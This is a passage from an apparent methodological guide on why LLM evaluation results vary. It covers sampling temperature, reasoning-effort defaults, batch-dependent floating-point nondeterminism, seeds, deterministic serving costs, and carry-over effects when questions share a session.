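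The study's main finding, that the irrelevant passage lowered accuracy by 12.3 percentage points, still holds because each model answered both versions of a problem under the same settings, whatever they were. A finding about consistency is less secure. With the passage added, models that reason by default changed their answers between repeats slightly more often, while models without a reasoning mode gave the same answer more often, and that answer was often wrong. Akimitsu attributes this difference to reasoning, but temperature could be part of the explanation, since GPT-5.5 reasons by default and apparently ran at its default temperature, while the models without a reasoning mode ran at zero. GPT-5.5 is only one of 17 models in its group, so the effect may be small, but that depends on how many of the other 16 also ran at their default temperature.

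### Reasoning effort

Recent models still let researchers set the reasoning effort. Many of them write a hidden draft before they answer, and effort controls how many tokens go into it, as OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.2* explains. If $x$ is the question, $r$ a possible draft and $a$ an answer, the chance of getting that answer is

$$P(a \mid x) = \sum_r P_e(r \mid x)\,P(a \mid x, r)$$

Effort, written $e$, changes which drafts the model is likely to produce. Temperature affects the choice of every token in both the draft and the answer.

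Lowering the temperature and raising the effort setting can have opposite effects on accuracy. Suppose a model uses the right method in 40% of its drafts on a question and makes the same mistake in the other 60%, and that the answer always follows from the draft. Two runs then agree 52% of the time. If lowering the temperature makes the model produce the more common draft every time, the runs always agree and are always wrong. If more effort lets the model correct half of its mistakes, accuracy rises to 70%, but agreement rises only to 58%. A researcher who raises the effort to get steadier answers is testing a more capable configuration of the model, and the answers may still vary a lot.

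Randomness probably still matters with a reasoning model, because the error message gives the default temperature as 1, which is not a deterministic setting. A developer in the *GPT-5 models* thread raised this concern by asking whether such models choose their tokens deterministically, after another developer suggested that nobody needs to worry about temperature with them.

Without a temperature of zero, a researcher has to average scores over several runs to reduce the effect of randomness. Suppose models A and B each always give the same answer on 400 of the 500 questions, and each has an even chance of being right on the other 100. The standard deviation between runs is then one percentage point for each model's score and 1.4 points for the gap between them, so a two-point lead in a single run could easily be luck. Averaging five runs of each model reduces the standard deviation of the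 gap to 0.6 points but costs five times as much.

### Changing defaults

Default effort levels have changed from one model to the next. OpenAI's default was "none" for GPT-5.2 and is "medium" for GPT-6.1 Sol. Anthropic's was "high" for Opus 4.8 and "medium" for Opus 5.5, and is "high" again for Fable 5.2.

A researcher who tests Opus 5.5 at its default effort and then changes only the model name to Fable 5.2 will compare Opus at medium effort with Fable at high effort. Anthropic warns that such a request succeeds and that the change shows up only in the cost, speed and results. If Fable scores two points higher, some or all of the gain may come from the extra reasoning. The extra reasoning can also lower Fable's score, because it counts towards the limit on response length. If the limit is low, Fable may run out of tokens before it writes any answer, and a careless script will mark the empty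 response wrong. In Akimitsu's pilot, Gemini 3.1 Pro hit an 8,000-token limit before finishing its answer on three of six calls, so Akimitsu raised the limit to 32,000 for the main study.

Setting the effort explicitly removes the accidental difference between defaults, but two models set to "medium" may still reason for different lengths, because the label doesn't specify a number of tokens. The same prompt can also affect their reasoning differently. A line such as "answer directly without deliberating" usually stopped Fable 5.1 from reasoning, but in Anthropic's tests it didn't stop Fable 5.2 at medium effort or above. Researchers also can't turn reasoning off in Fable 5.2 to get a baseline, because the API rejects the attempt.

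Gateways can drop or change the effort setting too. Until 22 June 2026, OpenRouter ignored its standard effort setting on Claude 4.6 and newer models, although a separate setting called "verbosity" did control effort. When Vercel's gateway applies its shared effort setting to Gemini 3 models, it keeps "low" and changes every other level to "high".

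## Why can identical requests at temperature zero give different answers?

Hosted models often give different answers to identical requests at temperature zero, even though the software always takes the token with the highest logit. The main reason is that the server makes small rounding errors when it computes the logits, and these errors depend on how many other requests it is processing.

### Rounding and the order of addition

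Computers store most fractional numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits. If a computer kept three digits, 1,230 plus 23.4 would come to 1,250, because 1,253.4 doesn't fit. How much gets lost depends on the order of the additions, as in this example from Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which the AI company published in September 2025:

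$$(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20} = 0 \qquad\qquad 0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20}) = 0.1$$

In the first calculation, 0.1 is so small relative to $10^{20}$ that it is rounded away before the subtraction. In the second, the two large numbers cancel first, so 0.1 remains.

The numbers inside a language model are much less extreme, but servers usually store them less precisely. Many use BF16, a 16-bit format with only two or three significant digits. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li et al., 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in this format. After 1, the next number that BF16 can represent is about 1.0078. Adding the two small numbers first makes 0.0043, which is just over half the gap between them, so the total rounds up to 1.0078. Starting with 1 gives exactly 1, because each small number is less than half the gap and is rounded away. In FP32, a 32-bit format, both orders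 give the same result.

### Why other people's traffic changes the order

Most of a model's computation is adding up long lists of products. A GPU, the kind of chip that usually does this, has many cores working in parallel. A large batch has enough separate sums to keep every core busy, so each core can add up a whole sum by itself. With a small batch, some cores would sit idle, so the software may split each sum into pieces, give the pieces to different cores and combine the partial results. This is faster, but it groups the additions differently. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes other choices that depend on the batch, such as how several GPUs combine their results when they share one model.

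Servers with standard settings lack batch invariance, which means that the numbers computed for a request can depend on how many other requests share its batch. The batch size depends on how many other customers are using the model at that moment, so a researcher can send the same request twice and get slightly different logits. This can happen without any of the other customers' text reaching the answer. Such a leak would be a different and more serious fault.

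If a server received exactly the same requests in the same batches, it would return the same answers. Thinking Machines multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU and got exactly the same result each time. In some GPU programs, cores finish in an unpredictable order and each adds its result to a running total as soon as it is done, but the programs that language models use to generate text generally don't work this way. People often blame this process for the differing answers, and Yuan and colleagues give roughly that explanation in a passage that Thinking Machines quotes and disputes. Servers that run on ordinary processors or on Google's TPU chips also have the batch-size problem.

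Yuan and colleagues compared different batch sizes and hardware but did not test whether an identical set-up gives the same output each time, so their experiments don't show which of the two explanations is right. A small check by Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, supports Thinking Machines' explanation. Llama-3-8B's answers stopped varying when they ran it on their own GPUs without the usual techniques for serving many requests quickly.

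A prompt cache can also change the order of addition. It stores intermediate results for the opening of a prompt, which the server reuses when another request begins the same way. For each new token, the software adds up contributions from all the earlier tokens in blocks. Thinking Machines gives the example of 128 tokens and a block size of 32. Without a cache, the software needs four blocks. If 80 of the tokens are already in the cache and the software handles cached and new tokens separately, it needs three blocks for the 80 and two for the remaining 48. A researcher who sends one prompt ten times may therefore get the first answer from a full computation and the other nine from computations that use the cache, and the last digits of the logits can differ between the two.

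### From a rounding error to a different text

Most rounding errors have no effect on the text, because the top token is well ahead of the second. They matter when two tokens are nearly tied. Yuan and colleagues report a case in which one model produced the same words on two different set-ups until the choice between "know" and "have". On the first set-up, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" had 43.91%, so greedy decoding picked "know". On the second, it picked "have", which led by 46.65% to 46.64%.

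The probabilities also show how small the numerical change was. On the first set-up the two logits differed by $\ln(49.75/43.91)$, or 0.125, and on the second they were almost equal. BF16 numbers between 16 and 32 are exactly 0.125 apart. If the logits were in that range, a single rounding step made them almost equal.

At a temperature of 1, a small shift $\delta$ in a token's logit changes its probability $p$ by about

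$$\Delta p \approx p(1-p)\,\delta$$

A shift of 0.125 in a token's logit moves a probability of 50% by about three points, but one of 99% by about a tenth of a point. *Forty Questions* (Parikh, 2026), a study that identifies hosted models from one-word answers, mentions a consistent finding: the variation is largest for tokens with probabilities between 10% and 90%. Rounding errors thus mostly affect questions for which the model gives no single answer a probability near 100%.

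Once one token differs, the model is continuing a different text. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) sent 350 requests to Llama-3.1-8B one at a time, then sent them again at six per second and compared the answers. The two answers to a request usually matched for hundreds of tokens, but after the first difference, most pairs diverged again almost immediately. Long answers are more likely to diverge because they contain more near-ties. If one token in 10,000 flipped, 2% of 200-token answers and 63% of 10,000-token reasoning drafts would contain at least one flip.

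Thinking Machines measured the effect on one prompt. It sent "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B, an open model, 1,000 times at temperature zero and generated 1,000 tokens each time. This produced 80 distinct texts, and the most common appeared 78 times, so two answers picked at random would have matched less than 8% of the time. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, including the words "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in". At token 103, 992 of them continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". The answers must have split many more times after that to produce 80 distinct texts.

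When Thinking Machines replaced the standard code with batch-invariant code, all 1,000 answers were identical. This is strong evidence that batch size caused the earlier variation, because the model and prompt stayed the same. But it provides little evidence about test scores. Queens is part of New York City, so both versions of the birthplace are correct, and a marking script would have accepted either.

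### How much scores change

Atil and colleagues ran each of eight multiple-choice question sets ten times on five hosted models, including GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B, at temperature zero with a fixed random seed. Accuracy differed by up to 15 percentage points between the best and worst of the ten runs.

The paper also reports a gap of up to 70% between "best possible" and "worst possible" performance. Best possible accuracy counts a question as correct if at least one of the ten runs got it right, while worst possible accuracy counts it only if all ten did. The gap is therefore the share of questions that the model got right in some runs and wrong in others. For Mixtral-8x7B on college mathematics, the two figures were 75% and 3%, so the model was inconsistent on 72 of the 100 questions. No actual run scored either figure, but the paper's discussion mistakenly gives the 72 as an example of the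 difference between actual runs.

The gap between best and worst possible accuracy can be large even when scores are fairly steady. Suppose a model has an independent 30% chance of getting each of 100 questions right on every run. Its score would have a standard deviation of 4.6 points, and ten runs would typically span about 14 points. But best possible accuracy, which counts a question as correct if any run got it right, would be 97%, and worst possible accuracy, which counts it only if every run did, would be practically zero. The gap also widens with more runs, so it shouldn't be compared across studies with different numbers of runs.

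The instability varied widely between tasks. On a set of simple logic puzzles, GPT-4o chose the same option in all ten runs for 99.6% of questions. On college mathematics it did so for only 50%, and its full text was never identical across all ten runs. Longer answers tended to be less stable, as we would expect if near-ties cause the differences. Atil and colleagues could only guess at the cause because the models' providers controlled the servers. The five models they tested are also old by now.

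Xin and colleagues controlled the server and varied only its load. This changed the answers to 33 of 1,319 grade-school maths problems (2.5%) in SGLang, a widely used program for serving models. The same rate would affect about 12 of the 500 questions in the comparison of models A and B. If each of those 12 answers were equally likely to change from wrong to right or from right to wrong, a model's score would typically shift by 0.7 points between runs, and the gap between A and B by one point. The actual shifts are probably smaller, because some changes would replace one wrong answer with another. Batch effects alone are unlikely to produce a two-point lead on short problems like these.

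The risk is greater for models that reason at length. Yuan and colleagues tested four small open models with greedy decoding on 12 set-ups, covering every combination of two GPU types, two GPU counts (two and four) and three batch sizes (8, 16 and 32). The table gives the standard deviation of accuracy across the 12 set-ups, in percentage points. AIME 2024 has 30 competition problems, and MATH500 has 500 easier ones.

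| Model | AIME 2024, BF16 | AIME 2024, FP32 | MATH500, BF16 | MATH500, FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasons) | 9.15 | 0 | 1.04 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (reasons) | 4.60 | 0 | 1.59 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.71 | 0 | 0.83 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.92 | 0 | 0.94 | 0.13 |

The paper's abstract describes the 9.15 as "up to 9% variation in accuracy", but it is a standard deviation, so the highest and lowest scores were further apart than that. Deciding each of the 30 problems by coin toss would give about the same standard deviation. Much of the variation comes from the small size of the test, since each problem is worth 3.3 points. On MATH500, which has as many problems as the test of A and B, if each model's score had a standard deviation of one point, the gap between two models would have a standard deviation of about 1.5 points, and a two-point lead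 could easily arise from that variation.

The length of the answers changed even more than the scores. For the two DeepSeek models on AIME, the length of the answer to a given problem had an average standard deviation of over 9,000 tokens in BF16, which would badly distort a study of how efficiently a model reasons. Over 90% of the first DeepSeek model's MATH500 answers diverged at some point in BF16, compared with 2.2% in FP32. These results combine the effects of batch size and hardware, which is reasonable for judging hosted models because a provider may well use more than one type of chip.

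### Replaying the same requests the next day

Zhu and Zhang (2026), in *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, ran into this problem when they tried to use a hosted Qwen model as a judge to rank ten candidate solutions to an arithmetic problem. They sent 100 requests at temperature zero with a fixed seed, then sent exactly the same bytes again at least 24 hours later. Before collecting the data, they had preregistered a pass mark of 99 identical rankings out of 100, and the judge produced 78.

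Agreement was higher on other measures. The top-ranked candidate was the same in 95 of the 100 replays, and 98.6% of all pairs of candidates kept their order. A ranking of ten contains 45 pairs, so one swap between two nearly equal candidates is enough to prevent an exact match. Zhu and Zhang acknowledge that their task produced many near-ties, and judges that compare clearly better and worse answers may be much more stable.

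One study first called the differences between answers collected on two days "overnight drift", assuming the provider had changed something in between. It then replayed the requests five times a day on two days. Median agreement was 80.5% between replays on the same day and 80.0% between replays on different days, so the delay made no measurable difference. Five more days gave nearly the same result. Without the same-day replays, the differences between days could easily have been mistaken for a change to the model. The same test on models from four providers gave same-day medians of 74% for Mistral, 78% for Qwen, 85% for OpenAI and 88% for DeepSeek.

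Sometimes the date matters because the prompt includes it. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, noticed that the standard template for Llama 3.2 inserts the current date into the prompt. When their tests ran past midnight, the model received different text from requests that looked identical in their script. For this reason alone, up to 37.6% of prompts appeared to give different results on different GPUs.

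Zhu and Zhang also ran an open model on their own server in batch-invariant mode. With no other traffic, 98.7% of well-formed rankings matched. When they added eight streams of background requests, agreement fell to 89.3%, close to the level of the hosted models. This shows that load can cause about as much instability as they had seen in the hosted models, though it doesn't prove that load was the cause at the four providers. It also shows that batch-invariant mode doesn't guarantee identical answers. The test covered only one model and an older version of the serving program vLLM, so newer versions may do better.

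### What a random seed controls

A random seed is the starting point for the generator that produces a program's "random" numbers, and the same seed always yields the same sequence. At temperatures above zero, the software uses these numbers to sample tokens, so fixing the seed removes the variation that sampling causes. Greedy decoding doesn't sample, so the seed has no effect on it.

A seed can't guarantee the same output at higher temperatures either, because it doesn't affect the logits. In the three-token example, suppose the software picks the first token whenever the random number is below that token's probability of 0.665. A random number of 0.6649 selects the first token, but if rounding lowers the probability to 0.6648, the same random number selects the second. Yuan and colleagues also warn that a different order of computation can change the sequence of random numbers that a fixed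 seed produces.

A seed works well when the arithmetic is stable. Yuan and colleagues ran Qwen2.5-7B on AIME at a temperature of 0.7 on six set-ups, with 64 runs on each. In FP32 the average score was identical on all six, which would be very unlikely unless the set-ups shared their random numbers and the arithmetic barely changed. In BF16 the averages differed slightly. Xin and colleagues combined a seed with batch-invariant serving, and sampled texts from models with up to 70 billion parameters repeated exactly under different batches and cache states. A customer who can send a seed but can't control the server can't ensure batch-invariant serving, and providers make correspondingly modest promises about seeds.

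### Mixture-of-experts models

Many large models are mixtures of experts, in which a router sends each token to a few of many smaller networks, called experts. Some people suspect that this makes hosted models less repeatable. If each expert can accept only a limited number of tokens at a time, other customers' tokens could fill an expert and force a researcher's token to go elsewhere. The answer would then depend on what else was in the batch, not just on the batch's size. Batch-invariant arithmetic couldn't fix this, because it makes the same calculation give the same result, and here the calculation itself would change. Xin and colleagues explicitly assume that a request's result depends mathematically only on its own input.

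Rounding could also affect the router. If two experts are nearly tied for a token, a tiny error can change which one receives it, just as it can change which of two words the model writes.

There is only weak evidence that routing matters. In Atil and colleagues' tests with worked examples in the prompt, Mixtral-8x7B, a mixture of experts, was the least consistent of the five models on seven of the eight tasks. But it was also one of the less accurate models, and models that give similar probabilities to competing answers are less stable anyway. Qwen3-235B is also a mixture of experts, and batch-invariant code alone made all 1,000 of its texts about Feynman identical, so competition for experts can't have affected those answers. Models without experts, such as Llama-3.1-8B, also vary with the batch. Competition for experts may still matter on some commercial servers, but outsiders can't check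 whether a provider limits how many tokens an expert accepts.

### Deterministic serving and its cost

By the start of 2026, both vLLM and SGLang offered modes that make answers repeatable by fixing the order of addition. These modes don't use some of the methods that make batches fast, so they slow every request in the batch, including those that don't need repeatable answers.

| Test | Standard serving | Repeatable serving |
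|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines: time for 1,000 answers of about 100 tokens from Qwen3-8B | 26 seconds | 42 seconds |
| Gond and colleagues: output of SGLang with 11 requests | 931 tokens per second | 415 tokens per second |
| Xin and colleagues: time per token in SGLang's own mode | 1 | 1.6 to 6.3 |
| Xin and colleagues: time per token in vLLM's own mode | 1 | 2.8 to 10.3 |
| Xin and colleagues: time per token with Detent | 1 | 1.04 to 1.17 |

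In Gond and colleagues' test, only one of the 11 requests needed a repeatable answer, but all 11 ran more slowly as a result. Their system, LLM-42, avoids this by generating tokens at full speed and then recomputing them in groups of a fixed size, which fixes the order of addition. If recomputing produces a different token, the system goes back to the last token that matched and continues from there. More than half of the requests needed no correction, and requests that don't need to be repeatable can skip the recomputation. Xin and colleagues' system, Detent, keeps most of the fast code but prevents the batch from affecting which methods the code uses.

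Making the arithmetic batch-invariant isn't enough if traffic can still affect results through other parts of the server. *Vosti* (2026), a paper on how to specify and verify deterministic serving, points out that the scheduler and the cache must not affect the result either, because they decide which tokens are processed together. Cooper and colleagues explain that most batch-invariant code can also give different results on different types of GPU. Their own version of the model's main calculations gave exactly the same results on three types, but it uses FP32, which is slower than BF16.

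Gond and colleagues reported in January 2026 that repeatable serving was used mostly for debugging and verification. Zhu and Zhang's tests that summer suggest that ordinary customers weren't getting it, since none of the four providers came close to repeating outputs exactly. Detent's low overhead may change that, but Xin and colleagues published it only in November. Repeatable modes are also server settings, so researchers using a hosted model can't turn them on unless the provider offers them.

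Repeatable serving wouldn't make a single score more accurate, because a greedy run still gives the model either full marks or none on a question where it is evenly split between right and wrong answers. Yuan and colleagues therefore recommend that researchers with enough resources sample several times at a temperature above zero and report the average with error bars. They suggest FP32 for researchers who can do only one greedy run, but only people who control the server can follow that advice.

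## Can earlier questions in a session change later answers?

Earlier questions can change later answers, but a plain API request includes earlier questions only if the researcher's script adds them. OpenAI describes each text-generation request as "independent and stateless", and Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* tells developers to resend the whole conversation each time to continue it. If a script sends each question in its own request, without any history, the model has no access to its earlier answers. But requests can share a history in several ways, and some are easy to miss.

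### How requests come to share a history

The simplest way earlier questions can change later answers is when an evaluation asks many questions in one chat or prompt. For example, *UNICBench*, which tests how well models count, puts all the questions about a document into a single prompt to save time.

Providers can also store the conversation. With OpenAI's Responses API, a request can refer to an earlier response or a stored conversation, and the server then adds the earlier messages to the input. Google's Interactions API works in much the same way and stores requests by default. Storage alone doesn't connect two questions, because a request continues an earlier one only if it includes the earlier one's identifier. A loop can connect them by mistake if it passes along the identifier of the last response. This is easy to spot from token counts, since OpenAI bills all the earlier input in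 a chain again and the input count therefore climbs from question to question.

Consumer apps such as ChatGPT have memory features that can carry information from old chats into new ones. Unless memory is off, a researcher who starts a new chat for each question may still be giving the model information from earlier questions.

Agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools, can also leave files behind. *NavHarness* (2026), a study of agents that navigate buildings, compares three arrangements: a new conversation for each task, one continuous conversation for all tasks, and a new conversation for each task with access to notes from earlier tasks. In the third, the agent starts each task with an empty chat history but can still read its earlier notes.

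### Retained reasoning

A reasoning model may or may not see its hidden reasoning from earlier turns. OpenAI has a setting that controls this. According to OpenRouter, "all_turns" includes reasoning from earlier turns, "current_turn" leaves it out, and "auto" uses the model's default. OpenRouter lists the setting as available only for GPT-5.6 and newer, but *New Responses reasoning.content, reasoning.mode, prompt_cache_options not documented by rejecting models* reports that GPT-5.4 accepted "all_turns" and GPT-5.2 rejected it. A researcher who compares two models in long conversations without choosing a value for this setting may be comparing one that sees its earlier reasoning with one that doesn't.

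Anthropic's API returns the model's reasoning as encrypted "thinking blocks", which the script sends back with the next message. These blocks make it harder to test whether an early mistake affects later answers. A researcher might correct the mistake in a recorded conversation and ask the last question again. However, according to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, Claude Fable 5.2 returns an error if anything before a thinking block has changed. The researcher can tell the API to drop the affected blocks, but then the two conversations differ in their reasoning as well as in the mistake. Removing the blocks from both versions gives a fairer comparison.

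Replication by another team has a similar problem. Only the account that produced a Fable 5.2 thinking block, or a linked account, can use it. If a second team replays the first team's conversations from an unlinked account, the API drops the reasoning and answers without returning an error. The second team may conclude that the first team's result doesn't replicate, when it has tested the model without its earlier reasoning. Anthropic offers an optional header that makes the response list the dropped blocks.

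### Anchoring, errors and refusals

Survey researchers have long known that the order of questions affects people's answers. Kang (2026), in *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality*, describes a 1997 Gallup poll that asked whether Bill Clinton and Al Gore were honest. Among respondents asked about each man first, 68% called Gore honest and 50% called Clinton honest, a gap of 18 percentage points. Among those asked about each man second, the figures were 60% and 57%, a gap of 3 points.

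Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, measured a similar effect in 22 open models with 3,600 pairs of yes/no questions, such as whether chess is a sport and then whether it is mainly a hobby. Armstrong wrote the model's first answer for it, once as "Yes" and once as "No", and compared the log-odds of "Yes" on the second question:

$$\kappa = \ell(q_2 \mid \text{Yes}) - \ell(q_2 \mid \text{No})$$

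The two conversations differed by only one token, so that token must have caused the shift. For example, if the log-odds of a second "Yes" are 0.5 after a first "Yes" and −0.5 after a first "No", then $\kappa$ is 1 and the chance of a second "Yes" is 62% after "Yes" and 38% after "No".

Earlier answers in a session can shift a model's later answers either towards them or away from them. In one small Qwen model, changing only the system prompt reversed the direction of the shift for many pairs of questions. A researcher therefore can't correct for anchoring by assuming that every model leans towards its previous answer.

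A model's mistakes can also carry over into later answers. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) reports that deleting the model's past replies partly restored its accuracy on maths problems revealed over several turns. In some of the conversations where deletion helped, the model had invented a detail early on and kept relying on it, or had continued a flawed argument until it concluded that the problem was impossible.

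Refusals seem to persist most strongly. In *Old Habits Die Hard*, Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026) simulated 100 conversations for each of three open models on each of six datasets. On one set of harmful requests, the models refused 90% of the time after a refusal and 33% of the time after complying, a difference of 57 percentage points. The difference was 59 points on the other set.

Much of that difference probably comes from the questions themselves. Simhi and colleagues placed similar questions next to each other, and a model that refuses one request for a weapon will tend to refuse the next even if the first has no effect on its answer. They also ran a control on Llama-3.1-8B, comparing answers to the same question after different histories. The table for that control implies differences of only 17 and 5 points on the two sets, which is still enough to distort a safety test but far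 less than the headline figures suggest. Persistence also faded when they shuffled the topics, which fits either an effect of the earlier exchanges or the similarity of neighboring questions.

The study also tested GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, but not on refusals, because the providers' filters would have interfered. On factual questions, the models were 2 to 14 percentage points more likely to answer wrongly after a wrong answer. Some of this increase may again be due to neighbouring questions being similarly difficult.

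### Several questions in one prompt

In *REST*, Pan, Pei and colleagues (2025) gave 34 models several problems at once and rotated each problem through every position in the prompt. DeepSeek-R1 scored 96.2% on grade-school maths problems whether it answered them singly or in groups, but grouping cut its accuracy on the AIME 2024 competition from 82% to 52%. Grouping also changed how models compared. On MATH500, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 97.2% and DeepSeek-R1 97.0% when they answered one problem at a time, but 70% and 92% when they answered several. These results suggest that giving every model the same grouped prompt isn't enough to ensure a fair comparison, although *UNICBench* describes its grouped prompts as maintaining one.

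Those models are old now, but newer ones have the same problem to a lesser degree. Li, Brockmoeller and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition*, selected questions that a model had answered correctly in all three separate attempts, then put several of them in one prompt. Claude Opus 5 lost about seven points on GPQA-Diamond with ten questions per prompt.

The models reasoned less about each question when a prompt contained more questions. With $k$ questions in a prompt, the reasoning per question shrinks to roughly $k^{-0.54}$ of its usual length, taking the median across models and datasets. Ten questions would leave each with about 29% of its usual reasoning. Li and colleagues found no loss of accuracy on two sets of factual questions that need little reasoning. The losses were concentrated on questions that normally take long reasoning. The overall loss can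 still be small. For example, Opus 5 lost only 0.9 points on the full GPQA-Diamond set with six questions per prompt.

Grouping questions can also improve scores. In *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026), a test of forecasting in simulated worlds, the models' average penalty on forecasts of rare events fell from 0.241 bits with one question per prompt to 0.137 with four. In the single-question version, GPT-5 Mini apparently copied an example from the prompt, giving a forecast of exactly 0.65 on 24.5% of questions. It did so in only 1.9% of prompts with two questions. Leaving out those answers reduced the single-question penalty to 0.208, so copying explains only part of the improvement.

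When a model reads several questions in one pass, each answer can depend only on what comes before it, so later questions can't affect earlier answers unless all the questions come before the first answer. *JevBench* (2026), a test of models that return probabilities for a fixed set of options, includes a model whose answer to each question is read at the end of that question. Adding questions at the end never changed this model's earlier answers, but reversing the order of the questions left its answers unchanged in only 13% of tests.

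Researchers often have a model grade items in groups, and the average score can hide how the grouping affects individual decisions. In *Judged in Company*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) had five small open models grade 2,000 items, either alone or in random groups of 25. On harmful comments and students' short answers, moving the items to new random groups changed 11% to 22% of the decisions, while trivial changes such as rewording the instruction affected 4% to 8%. Yet a standard measure of agreement with human labels barely moved, because agreement improved on some items and worsened on others. One model marked a student's correct answer as correct when it graded the answer alone, but as partly correct in two of three groups.

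The order of the other items accounted for most of the instability. Grading each group in nine different orders and taking a majority vote removed fewer than half of the changed decisions, partly because each group still contained the same items. Larger models, with 14 to 32 billion parameters, were steadier but still changed 6% to 15% of their decisions. On star ratings of reviews, an easier task, only 3% to 4% changed. Xie and Alanwar recommend grading ambiguous items one at a time and using a prompt cache for the shared instructions to recover most of the extra cost.

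### Agents that carry on from one task to the next

In *No Reset*, Froger, Bettini and colleagues (2026) ran the same tasks in fresh sessions and in sessions of up to 40 tasks. The tasks came from GAIA2, which simulates a personal assistant's work, and SWE-Bench Pro, which asks agents to fix real software. In the multi-task sessions, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 stayed on average within two points of their fresh-session scores, while DeepSeek v4 Pro scored 5.9 points lower.

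Earlier tasks can help with later ones. On SWE-Bench Pro, the agents inspected 24% to 32% fewer files because they already knew the code from earlier tasks. If an agent is also told whether each attempt succeeded, it can use that feedback on the next task. A high score may then partly reflect what the agent learned during the test.

But agents also carry over bad assumptions. One agent wrote a script that fetched contacts ten at a time and stopped at 130, and the script was reused in later tasks. Runs succeeded 77% of the time with scripts that had a fixed limit like this, compared with 87% with scripts that checked whether they had fetched everything. The comparison is observational, so harder tasks may account for some of the gap.

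The results became less repeatable even where the average hardly changed. GPT-5.4's average on SWE-Bench Pro fell by 0.2 points, but the share of tasks it solved in all three runs fell by 7.6 points. All three models performed worse with a larger context window, which let the agents keep up to 900,000 tokens of history instead of summarising it. Because summarising old messages affects the score, a study of long sessions should report when and how the software does it.

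### How much information is lost

Shared sessions also make a result less precise, because one early mistake can affect many later answers. Suppose a conversation contains $m$ questions, each question's result has variance $\sigma^2$, and any two results have correlation $\rho$. The variance of the conversation's average score is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{m}\left[1+(m-1)\rho\right]$$

The part in square brackets is called the design effect. It equals 1 if the results are independent, and it grows with $m$ because each result is correlated with $m-1$ others. With 20 questions per conversation and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is $1 + 19 \times 0.1 = 2.9$, so the 500 questions carry about as much information as $500/2.9 \approx 172$ independent ones. If the model scores 80%, the standard error is 3.0 percentage points instead of 1.8.

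The table shows how many independent questions 500 questions are worth in other cases.

| Questions per conversation | Correlation 0.01 | Correlation 0.1 | Correlation 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 481 | 357 | 227 |
| 20 | 420 | 172 | 75 |
| 100 | 251 | 46 | 16 |
| 500 | 83 | 10 | 3 |

The bottom rows are probably too pessimistic. The formula uses the same correlation for distant questions as for neighbouring ones, whereas Simhi and colleagues found that the most recent turn had by far the most influence. Still, a researcher who asks all 500 questions in one conversation can't tell from it how different the answers might have been in another.

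With 25 conversations of 20 randomly assigned questions each, the researcher can estimate the correlation between answers in the same conversation from how much the conversations' scores vary. At 80% accuracy, those scores would have a standard deviation of about 9 points if the answers were independent and about 15 if their correlation were 0.1. The researcher should then calculate error bars with the conversation as the unit, as Froger and colleagues do by resampling whole sequences of tasks. Running more conversations makes the estimate more precise but doesn't remove a bias that affects all of them, such as one caused by shorter reasoning.

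### Choosing between fresh and shared sessions

A shared session is the right design when the claim is about long conversations or about agents that do a series of tasks. In *Beyond the Final Prompt*, Tannenbaum (2026) had GPT-5.4 mini answer the last message of 180 real conversations with and without the earlier messages. A second model judged that 44.7% of the answers differed in a way that could change what the user did. When a summary replaced the earlier messages, 30.8% still differed from the answers given with the full conversation. Tannenbaum generated only one answer per condition, so both figures include some ordinary variation between runs. But the answers with full context also satisfied the request better, as one would expect when the last message is something like "Which one would you choose?" Testing such messages alone would measure a situation that users rarely experience.

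A shared session is a mistake when comparing models A and B, because the 500 questions are unrelated and the researcher wants to know how well each model answers each question on its own. It is also a mistake for grading and for safety tests meant to measure how often a model refuses a single request.

A researcher who has already used shared sessions can check the result by asking 100 of the questions again, first in fresh sessions and then in shared sessions with the order shuffled. *When AI Takes the Couch* (2025) compared fresh and shared sessions more fully. It used identical questions in the same order across 200 sessions. Half of the sessions were each one continuous conversation, and the other half used a new conversation for every question.

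The check also needs a few repeats in the original order, because answers can vary even when the order doesn't change. If 6 of the 100 answers change in an ordinary repeat and 7 change in fresh sessions, the history probably matters little. If 20 change in fresh sessions, the history matters even if the average score stays the same. Shuffling the questions requires rerunning the conversation in the new order, because a rearranged transcript would keep answers that the model gave after a different history.

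For multiple-choice questions, researchers should also vary which label goes with which option. Kang asked a small Qwen model pairs of questions in both orders and found that several apparent order effects depended on which label stood for which answer.

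## Can one user's request leak into another's?

People use "leak" for two different faults. In the first, a server responds faster to a prompt because another customer recently sent one with the same opening. The faster response reveals that somebody sent such a prompt, but none of their text gets into the answer. This fault was common until recently and mostly matters to researchers who measure speed or cost. In the second, a provider delivers one customer's answer to another. This is much more alarming, but there are few confirmed cases and the only published rate is tiny.

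### Timing and the prompt cache

A model has to process the whole prompt before it can produce its first token, which takes a noticeable time when the prompt is long. A prompt cache shortens the wait by reusing stored results when a new prompt begins the same way as an earlier one. After someone sends "The quick brown fox jumps", a prompt that starts "The quick brown fox runs" can reuse the results for the first four words. "A quick brown fox jumps" can't reuse anything, because the match has to begin at the first token.

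A provider can keep a separate cache for each user, share one within an organisation, or share one among all its customers. Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, tested 17 providers in September and October 2024 to find out which they did. Their null hypothesis was that one user's prompt does not affect how quickly the API responds to another user.

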